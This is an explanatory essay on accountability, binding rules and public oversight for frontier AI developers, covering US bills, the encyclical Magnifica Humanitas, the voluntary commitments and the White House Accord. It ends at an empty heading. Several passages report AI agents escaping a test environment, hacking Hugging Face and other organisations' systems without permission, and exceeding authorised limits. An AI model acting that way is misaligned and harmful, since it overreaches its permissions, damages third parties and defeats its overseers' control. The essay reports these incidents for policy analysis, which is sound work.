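# Corporate responsibility, binding rules and public oversight for frontier AI developers

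## What the proposals ask for and why they combine three parts

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human help. During 2026, legislators, researchers, the Pope and the companies themselves argued over who should answer for what these systems do. Many of the resulting proposals combine three parts: responsibility that can be traced to an identifiable company and person, legal duties that bind the company, and supervision by a public authority.

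Any law on frontier developers has to define who counts as one, and most drafters use numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that a discussion draft instead set the threshold at $500 million in revenues. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combines the two approaches. It applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test matters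 because a laboratory can train a dangerous model long before it sells anything.

A developer is one firm in an AI supply chain, the set of firms whose data, computing power, models, software and services together produce a working system. For example, a bank that uses an agent to handle loans may have bought it from a software company that pays a developer for the model. The developer may in turn rent computers from a cloud provider. The developer is upstream, nearer to the making of the model, while the bank is downstream. The bank is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

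The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, collected public comments on how to divide accountability between AI developers and deployers. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) found good reasons to look at both. Developers know things about the model that nobody else knows, and can manage some risks best. Deployers choose the setting, may train the model further on their own data, and see what happens when it is used. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about a model's intended uses, and deployers to report its real effects back. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, disagreed and asked regulators to concentrate on deployers, arguing that they make the decisions that matter most to society. That approach works tolerably for a biased hiring tool, but less well when a model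 does damage before anyone has deployed it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes such a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability mean different things, though people use the words interchangeably. Suppose a coach's brakes fail on a mountain road and passengers are injured. Responsibility is a task that belongs to a role and exists before anything goes wrong, such as the mechanic's job of checking the brakes. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The transport inspectorate, for example, can summon the company's operations director to go through the service log, and suspend the company's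 licence if her explanation is unsatisfactory. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, as when a court orders the company to pay the injured passengers.

One can easily happen without the others. An insurer can pay every passenger while nobody at the company explains what happened. Or the company can fire the mechanic but keep the director who halved the workshop's hours.

Scholars do not agree on the vocabulary. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes several typologies and does not claim a single one. Koppell's has five dimensions of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. Dubnick's sorts the words by setting, with liability as the legal term, answerability the organisational one and responsibility the professional one. The choice of label matters less than the fact that a law can secure one of these things without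 securing the others.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that people are responsible for a harm only to the extent of the obligations they held beforehand. For example, an inspectorate can blame a mechanic for a vehicle's brakes, because they were his job, but not for its route.

When an AI system causes harm, it is easy to blame the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent that froze customers' accounts after a human reviewer approved the freezes, at a rate of three hundred proposals a day. The book reads European and Indian data protection law as holding the company responsible for the accounts despite the approval, which it treats as evidence that the company designed its checks badly. It borrows the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a reviewer, meaning someone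 who absorbs the blame for a failure without the authority or information to prevent it. The book notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that runs an agent and the person who reviews the agent's work, so this remains an argument about the law.

### What each part supplies

Traceable corporate responsibility means that records identify which company and which person made the decisions behind an outcome, so that there is someone to answer for it. In the coach example, this requires both a service log signed by a mechanic and the memo in which the director cut the workshop's hours.

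A binding principle is an enforceable legal duty that sets a result or standard and leaves the method to the company. For example, a principle might require that a fully loaded coach be able to stop safely on any road it uses. A specific rule would instead require a particular action, such as replacing the brake pads at a given thickness. This part of the proposals provides the standard to which companies are held.

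Public oversight is supervision by a public authority that can obtain information, test claims and order changes. For a coach company, for example, an inspectorate can demand the log, test the coach on a ramp and take it off the road. Without an inspectorate, the director has a standard to meet but does not have to show any particular body that the company meets it.

The FRONTIER Act is an example of this approach in legislation. The bill as introduced would require a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that states which dangers it tests for and how it responds to them (Office of Rep. Trahan 2026, section-by-section summary). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, receive incident reports and license the independent organisations that check them.

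Anthropic's draft bill has a similar structure and also includes public oversight, but it gives the government a much narrower power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

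Neither is law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), reports that members of both parties support mandatory frameworks but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any statute uncertain. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act at the start of December and might go ahead without Obernolte.

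### Why the parts depend on one another

The argument for asking for all three at once is easiest to follow by taking one away.

Without records, nobody can enforce a duty to provide safe brakes, even with a law and an inspectorate in place, because the parts supplier blames the garage, the garage blames the driver, and the driver blames the parts. AI practitioners report a similar problem. In the interviews for *No One to Blame* (2026), an AI engineer says that it is "difficult to point the finger at someone". The study attributes this partly to the difficulty of tracing how an AI system reached a decision. Other causes include unclear legal requirements and the habit of blaming the system itself, which draws attention away from the people behind it.

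A legislature can avoid some of this by deciding in advance who pays, for example by making the coach operator liable regardless of who made the mistake. That rule would compensate the passengers, but it wouldn't identify which decision needs to change. If the liable party is a small firm at the end of the chain, the company that could have fixed the fault also has little reason to do so. The claim about traceability is therefore stronger for preventing accidents than for compensating victims.

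If there are records but no duty, everyone can see from the log that the director made a poor decision when she cut brake checks from weekly to monthly, but she has broken no rule. AI developers fill this gap with commitments they write themselves. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that without the system of outside examination in its August proposal, the safety floor would consist of "developer-made promises". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that developers have backslid on such promises over the past year, and insists that those who may gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. ARI campaigns for regulation, so its account of the backsliding needs checking against the record, but the argument does not depend on that account, because a company that writes its own promises can also rewrite them.

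This step in the argument has a weakness. General law almost everywhere forbids careless injury, so the director is never entirely free of duties. The disagreement is over whether a developer can work out from such a general duty what it must do before it trains or releases a model.

Finally, if the records and the duty both exist but only the company reads the records and applies the duty, it decides what the standard means and judges its own compliance. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them, when it chooses. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Researchers and victims can evidently investigate too, but they lack the power to demand documents or order a change. For that reason, ARI's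 proposal leaves every binding consequence to government, even where licensed private firms do the examining.

An official reviewer does not guarantee effective oversight either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework centered on compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to complete evaluations on time.

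*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that liability is not enough on its own. Expecting to pay for accidents gives an organisation a reason to take care and make repairs, but the paper argues that liability must be built into controls and evidence before an agent acts. Otherwise, it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". The amount of control needed depends on what the agent can do, from little for one that can only read files to much more for one that can change settings and launch jobs.

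### Magnifica Humanitas

One of the clearest statements of the combination is in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV (2026), which devotes a chapter to technology and power. Encyclicals set out the Catholic Church's position on a major issue, as Africanews explains in its report on the launch in May. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke at the launch.

In paragraph 105, Leo wants responsibility to be "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions, and he notes that opaque internal processes make this harder. He defines accountability as being able to identify who must account for decisions, justify them, monitor them, and where necessary challenge them and remedy the harm. This broad definition extends from traceability to liability.

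In paragraph 106, Leo writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and he asks for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does not abdicate. In the next paragraph, he says that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is insufficient while a few people choose those values, because their moral vision then becomes "the invisible infrastructure of these systems".

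Leo's grounds differ from those of the American bills. The FRONTIER Act is about catastrophic risk, while Leo starts from subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that decisions belong at the level closest to the people they affect. Catholics have usually invoked this principle against an overbearing state, but in paragraph 71 he applies it to technology companies, which he regards as the highest level in the digital world because they hold the expertise, the data and the power to decide. He therefore calls for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and routes of appeal. In paragraph 72 he calls on states and transnational institutions to guarantee fair rules, and in paragraph 108 he asks that communities themselves take part in oversight.

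Most of Leo's argument would still apply if frontier models turned out to be perfectly safe, whereas much of the case for the bills would not. But he names no agency, threshold or penalty in these passages, so a legislator who agreed with him entirely would still have to draft the whole law.

### Independent oversight inside the company

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He also wrote that AI companies need more internal separation of power than ordinary firms have. Two members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its content decisions, responded that even well-drafted rules would leave a gap.

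Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, agree that legislation is "necessary, but insufficient" because by the time legislators have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next, and some institution has to act in between. They ask for overseers whose rulings bind the company and whose funding and membership it cannot control, standards it cannot alter for convenience, and published decisions with reasons. In practice, the overseers' funding would be irrevocable, and members would serve fixed, staggered terms, during which the company could remove them only for cause.

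They judge Anthropic to be ahead of many peers but short of this standard. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, has appointed a majority of the board. But the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that few people understand.

The two authors belong to the kind of institution they recommend, and they say it is still a work in progress. Its record is nevertheless substantial, with more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations, about three quarters of which Meta adopted in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. It is hard to know whether a board for AI developers would do as well, because holding back a finished model could cost a developer far more than restoring a deleted post costs Meta. Such a board is also not public oversight,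 since it has no power over a company that never agreed to create it. But it could act sooner than a regulator, which is a good reason to have a board in addition to public oversight.

### The case against

There are three main objections, and they pull in different directions.

Some people think existing law is enough because new duties would duplicate old ones, which courts can adapt as cases arise. Negligence, consumer protection and nuisance law already apply to AI companies, and NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that existing rules may already assign duties to different firms in the AI supply chain. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI over the July attack relies on general statutes about unfair competition and nuisance. Hoffman and Beato take a related position, "permissionless innovation".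 They oppose making developers seek approval before they release or operate a system, and would rely on a looser form of accountability to keep AI beneficial. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls that arrangement "extremely forgiving".

Others argue that the companies know best and move fastest. Amodei makes a good case for this view, though he now favours binding rules. He argues, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. The effects of a technology are also hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, he adds that if a rigid list of safety requirements is fixed in advance, 95% of the effort may go to requirements that matter little, while some of the largest risks are left off the list. A company can revise its policy when it notices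 this, but a legislature will take far longer. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic pressed for industry-led standards alongside government oversight. Even so, OpenAI concedes in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. At least in public, the large developers disagree mostly about who should write the details.

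The last objection is that binding duties entrench incumbents. Audits, lawyers and reporting systems cost roughly the same whether a firm has ten thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large firm can easily absorb the expense while a small one may give up. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a version of this argument at a panel covered in Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said conflicting state laws weigh most on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state altogether, and he wants one consistent national standard. But a single national law could also favor incumbents if the biggest companies shape it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones,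 which mirror what the industry already does. Such rules cost least for the firms that already follow those practices. Drafters address the objection with revenue and computing thresholds that leave most start-ups outside the law, although a start-up that builds on a covered company's model may still bear some of the costs through its contract.

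## Where self-regulation falls short

Self-regulation means that companies set, apply and enforce their own standards. Much of frontier developers' safety work began this way. Anthropic released the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, when no law required one (Anthropic, 2026). Developers also made joint promises to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026, so their record can now be checked. This section starts with the companies' incentives because some problems would arise even if every executive were sincere.

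### The incentive to hurry

A developer that spends three more months testing a model pays for the whole delay. It keeps paying engineers while the model earns nothing, and customers may sign with a rival. If the tests uncover a dangerous fault, most of the people who benefit are outside the company, such as patients at a hospital whose network an agent would have broken into. The company also avoids some lawsuits and embarrassment, but its own losses would usually have been a fraction of the total harm.

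Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model and must decide whether to test it for three more months or release it now. In this example, with invented figures, the market is worth $12 billion. If both companies release at the same time, each gets $6 billion. If one releases first, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Testing a model costs $1 billion and removes the danger. An untested model causes $10 billion in harm on average, of which its maker pays $2 billion and outsiders bear $8 billion.

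| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 5, B gets 5, outsiders lose nothing | A gets 1, B gets 8, outsiders lose 8 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 8, B gets 1, outsiders lose 8 | A gets 4, B gets 4, outsiders lose 16 |

If developer B tests, developer A gets 5 by testing and 8 by releasing now. If B releases, A gets 1 by testing and 4 by releasing. So A gains 3 by releasing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore release and get 4 each, when they could have had 5 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, though here the people who lose most are not among the players.

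If both companies promise to test, the promise alone doesn't change their payoffs. If a company would lose 2 in trust by breaking the promise, releasing still leaves it 1 better off than testing. An expected penalty of more than 3 would make testing the better choice. So would making each company pay for all the harm it causes, because A would then get nothing by releasing alone and would lose 4 if both released. A rule that made both companies test would leave each of them 1 better off than the race does, so a developer can sincerely ask for regulation while it continues to race.

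A conditional promise might also work. If A promises to test for as long as B does, and each can immediately see what the other is doing, both are choosing between 5 and 4 and will test. This depends on reliable verification and gets harder with each additional competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes several offers of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The companies had not defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

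Real companies differ from A and B in ways that can favour caution. Business customers may pay more for a model they trust, and a large enough disaster could ruin the company that caused it. A developer far ahead of its rivals can wait without falling behind. Some executives also care about strangers. Even so, people inside the industry acknowledge the pressure. At the launch of Pope Leo's encyclical in May 2026, Anthropic's Christopher Olah said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, faces "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He asked for informed critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Tells Tech Giants to 'Disarm' AI* (2026) presented his statement about incentives as an admission that developers cannot regulate themselves, which is more than he said.

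A developer that promises to stop if its models become dangerous gives up nothing when it makes the promise, because it has no such model yet. It has to give something up only once the model exists, and by then investors and customers are waiting for it. The company can still reword its promise at that point.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information about risks, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. The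 commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' original wording. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

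The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The leading developers therefore did, or at least documented, most of what they had promised.

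The companies did much worse on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 had published nothing that earned a point, and none scored above 67%. (The study gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure is possible with those company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but this is inflated because companies that produced neither passed automatically.

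A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also could not tell how much of this work the companies would have done without the commitments.

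The White House made the companies' commitments hard to check. It set up no way to monitor them, and it used phrases such as "advancing privacy" that almost any company can claim to satisfy. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, address the firms that can carry them out, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing.

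At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026 had signed. Two years after the summit, five of those seven had published a framework, while Mistral in France and Z.ai in China had not. It is easier to verify that a company has published a framework than that it follows one. The institute relied partly on the companies' own answers to judge how far they had put their frameworks into practice, and it classed the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

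### Grades and transparency scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for the summer 2026 edition of its index. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

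The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a fully independent review of its own safety tests, which left developers to judge their own conduct. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offered to pay the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI disclosed that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the testers could not have warned anyone before that use began. The frameworks rarely contained numerical thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish that a company has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leaders could also overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

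This index warrants caution. The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers build their own safety controls. The index also relied mostly on public evidence, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly. The panel graded companies against its own view of adequate safety, so a C doesn't show that a company broke its commitments.

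Transparency is easier to measure, and it has recently declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

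The fall occurred partly because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which tied for last place with 14. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training. It did not do so in 2025, even though its overall score was one of the highest.

The ranking suggests that voluntary transparency depends partly on companies' incentives. IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. Reputation does have some effect. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 edition, the companies made new information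 public on an average of 16.6 indicators, but this gain did not hold up when conditions changed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known voluntary promise in the industry was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy set AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind. Based on the two-company example, we would expect this sort of promise to come under pressure.

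Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now offers recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for its own safety work, and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. In some respects this is an improvement. Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the retreat on pausing but still considered the framework the most detailed in the industry and gave Anthropic credit for its plans for outside review.

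Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be, in the policy's words, "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*). Anthropic also drew on its experience with earlier versions of the policy. By the company's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy had led to stronger safeguards at Anthropic and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that California and New York then put into law. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted very slowly.

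In the payoff table, outsiders lose 16 when both companies release and 8 when only one does, so a lone pause still halves the harm. The argument about competitors, that such a pause makes the world less safe, therefore depends on an effect the table leaves out. The careful company's absence has to make things worse later, for example because a careless rival takes its place and sets the standard for the next generation of models. That could well be true, but nobody outside the company can easily test it, and every developer that considers itself more responsible than the others can make the same claim.

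Several frontier AI developers have written policies that let them relax their safety commitments if competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid. If each company relaxes its requirements when its rivals do, one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone.

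Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't back out of, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was an explicit commitment and that they should hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz thinks the company has largely replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable itself.

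The policy was always voluntary, and Anthropic changed it often. The changelog lists versions from September 2023, October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and version 3.1 followed version 3.0 in April 2026. Most of these revisions may well have been improvements, since Anthropic could hardly have anticipated the models of 2026 when it wrote the policy in 2023. But the freedom to make such corrections also let Anthropic remove the policy's central promise, and the people who had relied on that promise had no say.

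### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

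The accord calls for four layers of control at each company:

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models themselves.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
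- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

Infosecurity Magazine connects the reference to hacking with incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed, including four in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

Banks and listed companies use a similar arrangement of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review explains. It names no auditors and sets no qualifications, independence standards or testing methods for them. It does not require companies to publish the audit reports, and it gives the board committee no instructions for what to do if an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore comply by hiring a friendly consultant and ignoring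 the report.

The accord repeats several mistakes of the 2023 commitments, judged by the recommendations Wang and colleagues made a year earlier. It asks for "robust" controls without defining the term. It makes the same demands of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as of OpenAI. The public cannot check the results. The accord does go further than the 2023 commitments by adding an outside auditor and directors with a duty to follow up. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

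The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a more favourable view and argues that a public promise can have legal force even without a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks one. Courts might also come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, which would make it harder for a developer that ignored it to deny negligence. Cato likes the freedom to choose an auditor, which it thinks avoids the usual problems of government licensing. National Law Review regards that freedom as the accord's main weakness, because an evaluator that the company hires and pays is different from one that a public body appoints.

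Cato's argument is strongest for plain falsehoods. If a company announces that an external auditor has examined its controls and no auditor has, the FTC has a clear case. The FTC would find it much harder to prove that controls were not "robust", or even to discover this, since the reports can remain private. Such enforcement also gives lawyers a reason to advise clients to promise less, and it cannot reach a developer that promised nothing.

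Cato itself raises some of these difficulties. It asks what would happen if a new laboratory refused to follow the standard, who would decide whether controls were adequate, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also warns that because the accord doesn't define the government's powers, officials have wide latitude to pressure a company by other means, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's models. Supporters of regulation rarely mention this risk. A statute would limit regulators as well as companies, and companies that have dealt with an angry administration may come to value those limits.

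### Evidence from the chemical industry

The accord is too recent for anyone to measure its effects, and the studies of the 2023 commitments had no comparison group. The chemical industry is a better test of self-regulation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the US industry's trade association had adopted Responsible Care, which committed every member to codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and the safe handling of chemicals. In its early years, the programme had no independent verification and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

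King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical firms inside and outside the programme between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which larger plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted these emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

King and Lenox estimated that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Firms with worse environmental records than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

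The firms had not joined at random, so their slower progress may partly reflect what kind of firms they were. Routine emissions are also a poor guide to the risk of another Bhopal. Still, the result fits the prediction that a pledge with no penalty for breaking it attracts companies that want the reputation and can skip the work. It is much weaker evidence about programmes with outside checks and a real threat of expulsion, which the AI industry could also adopt.

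King and Lenox's method may matter as much to AI policy as their result. They could compare the two groups only because federal law made both report their emissions in the same way. Frontier developers publish no equivalent figures on, for example, how often their agents exceed their permissions. A researcher asking in five years whether signatories of the White House Accord had behaved better than other companies would need data that someone had compelled both groups to provide.

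### What voluntary action does well

Some evidence supports the argument that companies know best and move fastest. Anthropic had a safety framework in 2023, long before legislators had settled what one should contain, and legislators later borrowed heavily from companies' existing practices when they wrote statutes. Developers' staff also invented many of the tests that regulators now want to require.

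Companies have also made some costly decisions that no regulator ordered. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, Axios reported. The same month, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after further incidents. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

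These decisions count against any claim that a developer will always choose speed. They still fit the payoff example, because most of the pauses followed a public incident. After such an incident, a company expects to bear more of the harm from the next one, through lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so it has more reason to be cautious. The shelved release is better evidence for self-regulation, because OpenAI gave up a planned product on the strength of its own tests. But OpenAI also decided how long its pauses would last. It said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no one else had to agree.

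PYMNTS reported that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed. If the developers had kept quiet, the victims might never have found out. This is a strong argument both for giving developers credit when they come forward and for requiring disclosure. Reuters found that many such disclosures came weeks or months late, which strengthens the case for a requirement.

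### Which failures better promises could fix

A better voluntary promise would fix some of these problems. If it defined its terms, named a qualified auditor that the company could not dismiss for bad news, and required publication of the results, it would fix the vagueness of the 2023 commitments and most of the gaps in the White House Accord. None of this needs legislation, and the industry standards body that some developers want could do part of the drafting. The poor scores on these points are therefore evidence against particular promises and don't show that companies are incapable of making better ones.

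A developer's freedom to rewrite its own commitments is harder to classify. Anthropic could change its policy because it had kept the power to do so, but a company can give up that power, as Meta partly did when it agreed to be bound by the Oversight Board's decisions on content. A developer could put its promise to pause in a contract or trust that outsiders could enforce. Competition makes this unattractive, because the developer would be bound while its rivals remained free.

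Even the best drafting would not fix some other failures. A voluntary promise binds only those who make it, so the most reckless developer can stay out. Third parties bear most of the harm, but they have no part in the agreement and usually no power to enforce it. An auditor that works by agreement sees only what its contract allows, and it has no power over a company that refuses to hire one. Solving these problems requires someone with authority over companies that have not consented. A national law can provide that authority over developers within its reach, but not over a rival in a country with no such law, so some of the pressure to race would remain.

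## How a binding principle becomes an enforceable duty

A legislature can bind companies that never agreed to anything, but it first has to put the duty into words. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other people's computers. To address that danger, a legislature could write a binding principle: "A developer must take effective precautions to keep its models away from computers they have no permission to use." It could instead write a specific rule: "A developer must run every test of hacking ability on computers with no connection to the internet, and must keep a record of every command for two years."

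An inspector can check the rule in an afternoon by looking for a network cable and asking for the records. But if the agent escapes through a laptop that an engineer plugs into the test machines once a week to install updates, the developer has still obeyed the rule, because whoever wrote it didn't think of the laptop. Under the principle, the inspector could ask why the developer hadn't thought of it either. The principle is harder to apply before an escape, because the developer can't be sure that its precautions count as effective, and an inspector who doubts them has to argue with people who know the system far better.

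### What a legislature gains and loses

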